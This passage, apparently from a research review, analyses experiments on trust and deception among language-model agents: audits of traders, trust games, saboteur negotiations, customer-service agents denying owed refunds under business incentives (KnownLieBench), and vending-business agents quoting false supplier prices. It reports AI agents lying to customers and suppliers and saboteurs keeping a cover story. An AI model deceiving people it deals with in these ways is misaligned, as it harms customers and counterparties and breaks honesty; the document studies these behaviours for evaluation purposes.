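Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits with keeping the trader honest, and they give a condition for when it should. Let V be the trader's gain from getting a bad trade approved, L its loss if an audit exposes it, and p the chance that this happens. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, lying does not pay if

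p ≥ V ÷ (V + L).

They tested three combinations of gain and loss with q at 0.3. The chance of detection could therefore never exceed 30%.

| Incentives | V | L | Chance of detection needed to deter lying | Bad trades among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

By the paper's own condition, a trader that cared only about its payoff should have lied under the first two sets of incentives. But bad approvals were rare, and stayed below 1% even when the risk manager never audited, so something other than the threat of an audit must have kept them down. GPT-4.1 may tend to report such facts accurately whatever the incentives, as the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did in MixTalk.

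The evidence that a single random check is enough has a similar weakness. When audits covered all four claims, 26% of the audits failed. If each failure was due to one faulty claim, a check of one random claim should have failed about 6.5% of the time, or in about 20 of the roughly 300 audits. None did. Bad approvals remained rare, but checks that never caught anything can't be credited with that, unless the trader reported more carefully when it faced fewer checks, which would be odd. Some faults may also have shown up only when the risk manager compared several claims.

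Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they tested only one model, assumed that every audit reveals the truth, and did not include a trader that explains itself in ordinary prose. Without that comparison, it is uncertain whether the fixed form of the claims mattered or only the extra information in them.

Random audits still have one advantage over the checks in MixTalk, because the trader cannot predict which of its claims the risk manager will examine. A MixTalk sender knows the price and reliability of every check in advance, so it can lie where checking is expensive or unreliable. In both designs, though, the two sides meet only once, and a sender caught lying carries no record of it into the next episode. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a risk manager could audit a trader less often as its record of accurate claims grows.

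## Trust based on a partner's record

An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly can judge a new claim by how earlier ones turned out. Receivers in MixTalk had no such record because each episode was independent. A record helps only if the agent reads it correctly and changes its behaviour in the right way, and several experiments from 2026 are relevant to both steps. Their measure of trust derives from a game without such a record.

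### The trust game

In the trust game, one player, the trustor, receives $10 and may send any part of it to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran the game so that nobody could build a reputation or punish a partner. A selfish trustee would keep everything, so a trustor who expects selfishness should send nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021).

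The amount sent shows what a person is willing to risk, which is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire, but it is an imperfect measure of belief. A trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled money, and in 1995 the trustees returned about 30%. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that trustors lost money in many later experiments too. This is hard to explain if they saw the transfer only as an investment, and some of them may have sent money out of generosity.

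Researchers have adapted the game for language models with few changes. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) uses 36 versions of it and measures trust as the share of its budget that a model invests. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) adds a version in which the trustee can't return anything. Money sent in that version can only be a gift, so subtracting it from the amount sent in the ordinary game gives a cleaner measure of trust. The same study has pairs play seven rounds, and in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) a model plays several rounds against a scripted trustee. In these longer versions, the trustor can use the trustee's earlier behavior to decide how much to send.

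Before a partner has any record, an agent has to start from some expectation of how trustworthy it is. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured this expectation in 20 models. Each model saw five past transfers and estimated what share of the money the next trustee would return. A program then generated five new transfers to match the estimate, and the model answered again. Within about 20 repetitions, the starting examples no longer affected the answers, which reflected the model's own expectation. GPT-4.1's estimates were closest to the behaviour of human trustees, who return 37% on average in a pooled analysis of earlier experiments. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 gave lower estimates. The trustor breaks even at 33%, so small differences in expectation can determine whether a first transfer looks worthwhile.

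### An escape room where checking costs a coin

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures trust by the checks that an agent leaves out. Four agents, A to D, must put together a four-part password, and each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. Every agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Each agent has four coins, and in every round it makes one of three moves:

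- pass
- verify, which costs a coin and reveals one other puzzle to that agent alone, so that it can work out the answer itself
- volunteer a complete password

A correct password lets all surviving agents escape, and each scores the coins it has left. A wrong one kills the volunteer, who scores nothing. If no agent volunteers, the program eliminates one at random.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script that always holds the fourth puzzle, and Chen chooses in advance the games in which its answer is wrong. The others never see D make a mistake and can infer one only when somebody checks the fourth puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

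Because of the random elimination, an agent that checks a part risks more than the one coin it pays. Suppose an agent has all four coins, is sure of every part except D's, and expects nobody else to volunteer in this round. Let p be the chance that D is right. Volunteering at once earns 4p coins on average. If the agent checks first, it has three coins left and a three-in-four chance of surviving the round, which is worth 2.25 coins on average. It should check only if p is below 0.56. Without the elimination rule, the limit would be 0.75.

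Some models check often even before they have any information about their teammates, so a raw count of checks would partly measure that general tendency. Chen therefore compares each model, which carries a running summary from game to game, with a copy that has no memory of earlier games. If the model with the summary checks less than the copy, something in the record must have caused the difference.

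### Six models with a reliable teammate

The table gives the number of checks per game, for the three copies of the model together.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
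| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as often as before. GPT-5.4-mini's result is doubtful because Chen marks its drop as statistically significant in the main results but lists it in the appendix among those that chance could explain.

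The samples are small. Chen ran the condition with a reliable D five times per model and each pattern of failures ten times, and the games within a run depend on one another. The four large drops are still clear. Comparisons between models are less certain, and Chen treats them as descriptive.

### Whom the agents check after a failure

Chen also recorded the share of checks that went to D's puzzle. Multiplying that share by the total number of checks gives roughly how many times the agents checked D.

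| Model | Share of checks aimed at D: no memory / after one early failure | Checks of D per game: no memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% / 25% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% / 25% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7% / 48% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% / 28% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14% / 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
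| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% / 22% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

After D failed once early on, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro singled it out, checking it several times as often as their forgetful copies did. Chen describes the two Claude models as rechecking the whole team instead. That fits Opus, which made more checks of every kind than it did with a reliable D. Sonnet did not react to the early failure, making 2.19 checks a game after it and 2.20 without it. But when D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 a game and Opus's to 2.51.

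These counts also qualify the main result. With a reliable D, GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game than its forgetful copy, but only about 0.14 of those 2.38 checks were of D. The rest were of its own copies. The models seem to have learned mostly that the team as a whole works. One Opus agent explained its decision to check less by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games, which describes the team's routine more than any one member's reliability. Chen argues that an agent that had only learned to save coins would not respond to D's failures, and the last column of the first table supports this for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

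### Two failures together or apart

The spacing of the failures also mattered, at least for the two Claude models. Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D when D had failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when D had failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed. Chen suggests that the agents remember events as a short story, in which two failures in a row make D seem unreliable but two scattered ones don't form a pattern.

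Part of the difference arises because Chen averages over every game in which D was right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, three of those nine games came before the second failure, when the agents had reason to suspect D of only one. If the agents treated those three games like games after a single failure and the other six like games after two adjacent failures, Opus would aim about 43% of its checks at D and Sonnet about 46%. By this rough estimate, averaging accounts for more than half of the gap for Opus but only a third for Sonnet, so the evidence that clustered failures reduce trust more than spaced ones comes mainly from Sonnet.

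A good start made Opus more lenient towards a partner that later failed, but made GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro harsher. In the last three games of a run, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D when D's two failures followed three good games, and 55% when the run opened with the failures. Gemini's figures were 43% and 21%.

### Deaths from indecision

| Model | Checks per game | Volunteers per game | Deaths because nobody volunteered | Agents that survived | Score, D always right | Score, D wrong in games 1 and 2 |
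|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 68% | 84% | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 1.43 | 75% | 84% | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 82% | 83% | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 1.48 | 78% | 75% | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 1.52 | 83% | 74% | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 0.86 | 99% | 44% | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The columns on checks, volunteers, deaths and survival pool all the runs in which D failed at some point. For every model, most deaths came from waiting, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly all did. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safe policy.

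The rules of the game favour this conclusion because someone dies in every round without a volunteer. If waiting had no penalty and a wrong password killed the whole team, heavy checking would look wise. Chen accepts that the scores depend on this game's payoffs. Agents may also be reluctant to volunteer for reasons other than distrust. Only the volunteer dies if the password is wrong, but everyone escapes if it is right, so each agent has a reason to let another go first.

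Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are more useful for choosing a model. It did almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but it fell behind both Claude models when D failed twice at the start, a weakness that would not have been visible in a test with only reliable partners.

### A saboteur among five parties

Chen's D makes mistakes but has no interest in hiding them. The five-party negotiations of Sarker and colleagues, called TASMAN, include a party that has an interest in hiding its mistakes. TASMAN builds on the airport game but adds a vote after every proposal. The same five parties negotiate 20 projects. Each project has five issues with four options per issue, so there are 1,024 possible deals per project. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's. If no deal passes in 15 rounds, the talks fail.

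Four parties are honest, and at most ten of the possible deals satisfy all of them. In the main setting, two of the four are pragmatic and two are hard bargainers, who are instructed to reject offers that barely beat their reservation price. A second setting has three pragmatic parties and one hard bargainer. The fifth party gains more if the negotiation fails than it would from any deal. It is instructed to keep up a plausible cover and told that a rejection matters only when it is decisive. Otherwise, it can vote with the majority and look cooperative.

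A deal survives one rejection, so the honest parties can always outvote the saboteur, but only if all four of them agree.

From one project to the next, an agent keeps only a private trust score for each other agent, not the transcripts. Scores range from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. After each game, the agent reads the full public record and updates its scores by one of three methods.

One method adapts the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. The agent counts good and bad acts by each party. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is a good act. Demanding an option and then rejecting a deal that grants it, without explanation, is a bad one. Mere firmness counts as neither. A program then turns the counts into shares, so that every game with any evidence has the same weight, and reduces older evidence by 10%:

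good evidence = 0.9 × old good evidence + share of good acts in this game

bad evidence = 0.9 × old bad evidence + share of bad acts in this game

trust = (good evidence + 1) ÷ (good evidence + bad evidence + 2)

If a party performs three good acts and one bad one in the first game, its evidence is 0.75 good and 0.25 bad, and its trust score rises to 0.58. If it then performs only bad acts in the second game, the evidence becomes 0.675 good and 1.225 bad, and the score falls to 0.43. Because old evidence fades, the score always stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

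In the rubric method, the agent calculates five measures, such as how often a party cast a deciding rejection and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. In the free-form method, the agent chooses its own criteria. In both methods, the new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the rating for the latest game.

### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count an honest agent as detecting the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than each of the other three parties. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. By the fifth game in the main setting, agents detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. Averaged over all 20 games, the reputation system scored between 89% and 96% for the study's two main models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. Free-form judgement was the best method for Gemini, at about 98%, and the worst for Grok, at 75% without guidance.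 The rubric was worst for Gemini and best for Grok.

Grok's free-form scores were poor partly because it raised its trust in everybody, including the saboteur. Both models also gave most weight to whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise, and very little to obstruction. A party can be highly consistent by blocking every deal for the same stated reason. In Grok's free-form assessments with guidance, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while pragmatic parties gave it 0.31. In their private notes, the hard bargainers often treated steady rejection as a sign of reliability. The two methods with fixed definitions largely removed this difference between the roles.

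### Accurate scores and few extra deals

The next table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. Where it gives a range, the range covers the three methods.

| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 47–53 | 43–48.5 | 41–46.5 | 35.5–45 |
| Scores and guidance | 45–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 | 50.5–53.5 | 58–68.5 |
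| Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5 | 31 | 36.5 | 49 |
| Guidance, random scores | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Scores without guidance brought no statistically clear improvement in any column. With guidance, Grok had the largest gain, 23 percentage points, with one hard bargainer. The honest parties' surplus also rose by up to 45% in that setting. In its best condition, Gemini had more accurate scores than Grok, but it gained at most 16 percentage points.

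The other rows test whether the advice alone would have been enough. Advice with identical scores did not help, and the deal rate fell by about 5 points in three of the four columns. Random scores raised Grok's rate in the second setting by 10 points, which chance could explain. Its real free-form scores raised the rate by a further 13 points, a statistically significant difference. Accurate scores therefore helped, but only together with advice on how to use them.

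Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust–agreement gap. It is the highest deal rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions for using them, minus the rate it did reach. Nobody can try every instruction, so they estimate the gap's minimum size. They replayed the talks with guidance added, using the scores Grok had formed without guidance. In the second setting, the deal rate with scores from the reputation system rose from 35.5% to 66%. It rose only to 68.5% when Grok also formed its scores under guidance, so nearly all of the gain came from better use of the scores. In the main setting, the replay raised the deal rate by 3.5 to 8 points, too little to rule out chance.

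### What the guidance changed

Most failures were near misses in which an honest party proposed a deal that all four honest parties could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in its private notes that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

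Holding out for a better deal was often unwise. Suppose a hard bargainer gets 62 points without a deal, has an offer worth 77 and hopes for one worth 92. Rejecting the offer makes sense only if the chance of getting the better deal is above 50%. In the main setting without guidance, only 41% to 53% of games ended in any deal.

According to the guidance, a proposer who has already lost one party's vote must satisfy all the others. It also told voters that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is "likely near the best you can get". With this guidance, Grok's hard bargainers accepted more offers, and proposers more often built deals that could pass without the saboteur (41% to 52% of the proposals that Sarker and colleagues coded, compared with at most 13% without trust scores). Gemini disregarded its trust scores in 74% to 94% of its deciding rejections, regardless of the guidance.

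The hard bargainers were instructed to settle only on strong evidence that the other parties had conceded all they would. The advice told them to treat high trust scores as close to such evidence. Some of the gap may therefore come from agents faithfully playing a stubborn role, rather than from an inability to reason from trust to action. A version without hard bargainers would help separate these two causes.

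The choice of models also limits the result. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini already reached deals in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. Two models tested without reasoning often accepted deals below their reservation price, so their deal rates are hard to interpret.

### Corrupted partners in a stag hunt

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of up to five copies of one model play a stag hunt for up to four rounds. Choosing "stag" pays 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise, while choosing "hare" always pays 2. The agents choose in turn, and each sees the choices and reasons of those before it.

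The experimenters corrupt some agents without telling anyone. When a corrupted agent chooses stag, the program changes the choice to hare, has the model write a new reason to match, and shows both to the other agents. The changed choice also determines the payoffs.

In the main setting, three of the five players must choose stag for a hunt to succeed. If all five do, the hunt still succeeds when the program flips two of their choices but fails when it flips three. The hunt can therefore withstand at most two corrupted agents, or 40%. With one corrupted agent, 97% of hunts succeeded. With four, only 12% did, though 78% would have succeeded based on the agents' original choices. As Liu and colleagues stress, the collapse came mainly from the flipping, and less from agents becoming less willing to cooperate.

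That willingness was a mistake, because always choosing hare would have earned the honest players 2 per round. They earned 1.70 on average with three corrupted agents and 1.44 with four, so their regret against that policy was 0.30 and 0.56. Every agent was instructed to help the group reach the best outcome, which may have contributed.

An agent should choose stag if

4 × P(at least two of the other four choose stag) ≥ 2,

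which holds when each of the others chooses stag with a probability of about 39% or more. Liu and colleagues compared the models' choices with rules of this kind, with cutoffs to match each game. A rule that looked only at the reports so far in the current round matched 82.9% of choices. Adding the group's earlier rounds raised this to 84.6%, and weighting each speaker by its own record raised it only to 85.0%. The experiment therefore offers little sign that the models kept track of individual partners.

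Despite the title, it also does not test whether agents believe false reports. A corrupted agent's public report always matches the choice that counts, because the program flips both together. A test of belief in false reports would have to change the report without changing the real choice, which Liu and colleagues leave for later work.

### When to give up on a partner

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a stag hunt that includes false announcements. Four different models play five rounds, and every player broadcasts a single word before each round. If all four choose stag, each gets 10. A player who chooses hare always gets 3, and a player who chooses stag gets 0 if anyone else chooses hare. In one condition, a player announces "stag" every time and then chooses hare.

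Nearly all the loyal players chose stag in the first round, and 43% still did in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 per round. One round of stag followed by four of hare would earn 2.40, so they did about as well as a player that starts out trusting can. Qwen and Llama mostly kept choosing stag and earned 0.45.

El Mir and colleagues report that the agents noticed the betrayal within one round, which would make this another case of agents knowing something without acting on it. Their count of how often the models' reasoning mentioned betrayal makes that doubtful for Qwen and Llama. These persistent models mentioned it in only 16% to 21% of their reasoning texts, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen and Llama may have failed to use the record because they didn't take it in.

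Players can also be wrong to give up on a partner, even when they have good reason to call it unreliable. In another condition, the unreliable player defected only half the time. If the three loyal players had all kept choosing stag, they would have averaged 0.5 × 10, or 5 per round, well above the safe 3. Instead, the whole group chose stag together in only 12% of rounds, and the loyal players averaged 2.37, less than half of what they could have earned. Once one of them had given up, choosing stag earned the other two nothing, so no single player could have fixed this alone.

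## Telling a deliberate lie from an error or a role

A seller that says a failing gearbox is in good condition may be lying, but it may also have misread its instructions, or the experimenter may have told it to play a dishonest dealer. The honesty ratings of the grocery hagglers, the counts of broken promises and the fabrication scores in MixTalk do not fully distinguish these cases.

Before calling a false statement a deliberate lie, an experimenter should establish that

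- the agent knew the truth when it made the statement
- the statement served the agent's interest, or that of the party it works for
- neither the instructions nor the rules told the agent to deceive.

If an agent doesn't know that its statement is false, the statement is an error, not a lie. A false statement that serves the agent's interest is circumstantial evidence of a lie, because honest mistakes should hurt the speaker about as often as they help it. The condition about instructions is there because a customer wants to know what the agent does when nobody asks it to lie. An agent that deceives on request still says something it knows to be false, but the result mainly measures obedience.

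### A knowledge test before the conversation

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a benchmark that addresses all three conditions. Language models act as customer-service agents for companies that would rather not pay, such as one that owes a customer a refund to her card. The 112 cases come from eight fields, including airline refunds, rent deposits and health insurance, and a law or a retailer's published policy determines the right outcome in each. The customer is owed the remedy in 64 cases, and refusing it is correct in the other 48.

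Before the conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a question that doesn't mention the company's interests, such as whether the customer is entitled to the refund. If the model answers wrongly, the case does not count towards its lying score. Models answered correctly in 89% to 100% of the cases where the customer was owed something.

The same model then handles the case under one of three sets of instructions. An honest control gives it no reason to refuse. An incentive version adds a private business goal that favours the company but does not mention lying. An instructed version tells the model to deny the claim and give a false explanation. Afterwards GPT-5.1 judges the conversation, and a program counts a lie only if it can match the passage GPT-5.1 quotes to the agent's words.

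In the honest control, each of the 16 models with reported figures made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases. With the incentive, all 18 models averaged about 24%. Ordinary error can't explain most of that difference. The error rate is unknown for the two models without a control figure, including Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most frequent liars.

The next table gives the share of cases with a false claim when customers started out distrustful.

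| Model | Incentive only | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

A benchmark that told its agents to deceive would rate Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as equally dishonest, but when the models had only an incentive to lie, Gemini lied roughly one-sixth as often as DeepSeek. Even the incentive version does not fully rule out role-play, since a model could take a private business goal as a hint about what its employer expects.

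The knowledge test covers a single fact, whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. An agent might admit that the refund is due but invent a processing fee, and the test does not measure what the agent knew about fees. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under the incentive, it mentioned the owed remedy at some point. Excluding those conversations lowers the average rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with stored transcripts and leaves the order of the models much the same.

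The test also comes before the conversation, so it does not prove that the model still represented the answer when it replied. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into words it is disposed to produce, to look for traces of the answer in two models across 16 separate scenarios. When the customer asked her question, the signal for "entitled" was about equally strong under honest and deceptive instructions. When the model began its answer, the signal was weaker under deceptive instructions. This fits a model that has the right answer and then contradicts it, but the signal may be weaker only because the model is about to write "no". The researchers do not treat the signal as a measure of belief.

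The judge, GPT-5.1, also makes mistakes. On 60 sample items, human annotators rejected about 9% of the lies it had marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other judge to meet the researchers' standard, gave lying rates that differed from GPT-5.1's by about 7 percentage points on average. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one lies more than the other, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large enough to be reliable.

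### Customers who differ in trust

The customer in KnownLieBench is another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which can look up the record and the policy. A trust value between 0 and 1 determines how readily it does so. The value starts at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85 and carries over through the 14 cases in each field. When the customer catches a lie, its trust t falls by

0.10 + 0.45t,

so one detected lie takes a customer from 0.85 to about 0.37.

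A lie succeeds if the customer does not detect it and does not get what they are owed. In debt collection, where the company demands money that the customer does not owe, a lie only has to go undetected. The figures below are averages for the 11 models that lied in at least 20% of cases under the incentive.

| Result of the lies told | Customer starts with low trust | Customer starts with high trust |
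|---|---|---|
| Incentive only: detected | 72% | 32% |
| Incentive only: succeeded | 18% | 58% |
| Told to deceive: detected | 95% | 57% |
| Told to deceive: succeeded | 5% | 43% |

The customer's trust hardly affected how often these models lied. The rate stayed near 38% with the incentive and 91% with the instruction. Trust affected success largely by design, because the experimenters made trusting customers less inclined to check. The trust value therefore sets how credulous the customer is, not how well it picks the claims that need checking.

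Instructed lies may have failed more often simply because there were so many of them. A customer who has caught several lies checks more in the next case, so customers are less suspicious when lies are rare.

Training can change how successful a model's lies are without changing how often it lies, and an audit that only counts lies would miss this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. Training it towards honesty reduced lying under the incentive. Training it on the judge's verdicts about lying did not significantly change how often it lied under the incentive, but made its lies in the control conversations more successful.

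### Why allies seemed to deceive more than rivals

In KnownLieBench, the experimenters create the conflict of interest. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues looked for deception both with and without such a conflict. They had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulation, where the agents could talk freely. Each agent received its goals as a story, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. The agents' goals were aligned, competitive or mixed. The data are 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

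Shi and colleagues classed 28.65% of messages from agents with aligned goals as deceptive, compared with 21.65% for competitors and 19.31% for mixed groups. The gap between allies and competitors was much larger when measured per opportunity to deceive, because competitors hoarded resources and stopped talking. For example, if allies sent one message in 90 of 100 rounds and competitors in 40, these rates would give about 26 deceptive messages from the allies and 9 from the competitors.

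Silence explains the gap per opportunity, but not why a larger share of the allies' messages counted as deceptive. The "deceptive" label may also cover messages that were not lies. Allies have little to gain by misleading each other, so their messages are the least likely to meet the condition about interest, even though they have the highest share labelled deceptive. The allies also had about four rounds of "impulsive" deception for every premeditated one, and an unplanned false message looks the same as a mistake.

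Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from the early rounds to the late ones, as the resources ran out. An ally could have been hiding a shortage on purpose, or it could have promised supplies in good faith and then found they were gone. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by asking each agent in private, just before it writes, what it has and what it intends to do with it.

Competitors showed the opposite pattern, with about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. Across the groups, however, 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agent had planned to withhold something and did so, which Shi and colleagues call strategic silence. Such silence can mislead, but few people would call it a lie when a negotiator keeps its price limit to itself. MixTalk avoids this problem by scoring omission separately from fabrication.

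The finding about silence is more reliable than the ranking of allies and rivals. If a benchmark scores only messages, an agent can improve its honesty rating by saying less.

### Impostors who win without deceiving

In the game Among Us, some players have to deceive the others. Crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while impostors pretend to work and secretly kill crewmates. The players then meet, question one another and vote on whom to eject. Mirakhor (2026) turned the game into a benchmark called AmongUs-X in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* and ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models. The simulator records every movement, so it can check each alibi against that record.

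False statements alone proved poor evidence of lying. Crewmates want the group to have accurate information, but they had a hallucination rate of 26.3%. Mirakhor cut the rate to 7.8% by adding a filter on what agents could say. An experimenter who counted every false alibi as a lie would therefore mistake many of the impostors' errors for lies.

In AmongUs-X, agents also report what they believe at fixed points during the meetings. Mirakhor uses their answers and the game record to calculate eight measures of detection, deception, influence and how well statements fit the events, and compares them with ratings based on wins in cross-play. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at detecting impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only 0.22 with its skill at deceiving and 0.47 with its ability to survive. An impostor can win by staying alive and killing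 crewmates, even if nobody believes what it says.

A simpler explanation for the low correlation may be that the models hardly differ in their skill at deception. In self-play, every model's score for successful deception was below zero, and the families of open models scored close together. Differences that small would make it hard for any rating to correlate strongly with the skill. With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is also compatible with true values from roughly −0.25 to 0.6. The result is a good reason not to treat wins as a measure of deception, but it does not prove that the two are unrelated.

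Models that detected impostors better tended to survive less well as impostors, with a correlation of −0.62. This looks like the trade-off between persuading and judging that Mahmud and colleagues suspected. But the result comes from self-play, where a model's impostors face crewmates run by the same model. If that model is good at detection, its impostors are more likely to be caught, so the correlation could arise even if the two skills were unrelated.

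AmongUs-X measures how well a model can deceive, because the rules require impostors to do so. The difference between Gemini's two scores in KnownLieBench suggests that a model that lies well as an impostor might never lie to a customer.

### Private notes and suspicious phrases

A model's private reasoning seems to show its intentions more directly. In January 2026, an experimenter had four models play 162 games of So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Players need allies to survive but must eventually betray them to win. The models could write private notes before speaking.

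In 107 cases, the private notes contradicted the public message. One model privately planned to eliminate the yellow player with blue's help and then betray blue, but publicly told yellow that they could win together. The private plan is good evidence that the offer was insincere. But the game rewards betrayal, so the offer, like a bluff in poker, is weak evidence of how honest the model is elsewhere.

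Missing notes are harder to interpret. GPT-OSS 120B never used the note-taking tool in 146 games, and the experimenter inferred that it produced plausible talk without keeping track of the truth. But the tool was optional, and a model can form a plan without using it.

Phrase counts are even weaker evidence of deliberate lying. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. The experimenter also counted phrases that Gemini used to dismiss objections, including "Obviously" (67 times) and "You're hallucinating" (36 times). A person who tried the game reported that another model, Kimi K2, did hallucinate about who held which chips and said that active players had been eliminated. Some of Gemini's 36 accusations may therefore have been true, and we cannot tell from the count which ones were attempts to confuse an opponent.

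When four copies of Gemini played each other, the alliance bank disappeared. Over 16 games, the copies mentioned 377 times a "rotation protocol" for taking turns, and each won about a quarter of the games. The experimenter concluded that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with equals. The change in wording fits that conclusion, but the even split of wins does not support it, because four identical players should each win about a quarter of the time whether they cheat or not.

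Gemini's share of wins rose from 9% in short games to 90% in long ones, which the experimenter took as a sign that simple tests underestimate deception. Mirakhor's results are a reason for caution about that interpretation, since a model may win long games through better planning.

### A vending machine business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated and real businesses, uses a stricter rule. In its main simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2* scores the model by its bank balance at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can deal with each other.

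Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

One email from Claude Opus 5.5 is strong evidence of a deliberate lie. The model gave a new supplier a long list of prices that its previous distributor had supposedly charged, and every price was between 78% and 80% of the real one. A faulty memory would produce scattered errors, not nearly the same discount on every product. In its reasoning, the model had described the real prices as about 1.2 times a benchmark and planned to offer 0.95 times that benchmark. Dividing 0.95 by 1.2 gives 0.79, which is within the range of 78% to 80%. This is an ordinary way to calculate an offer, but the model lied by presenting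 the results as past prices.

In another run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and soon afterwards told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price, so the false quote served the model's interest.

Andon Labs' rule is less reliable when the only evidence of a lie is that the model had been shown the right number. A model can overlook a figure in a long text, so a single wrong price might be a mistake if nothing in the model's reasoning shows that it was deliberate. The rule also covers statements of fact better than promises.

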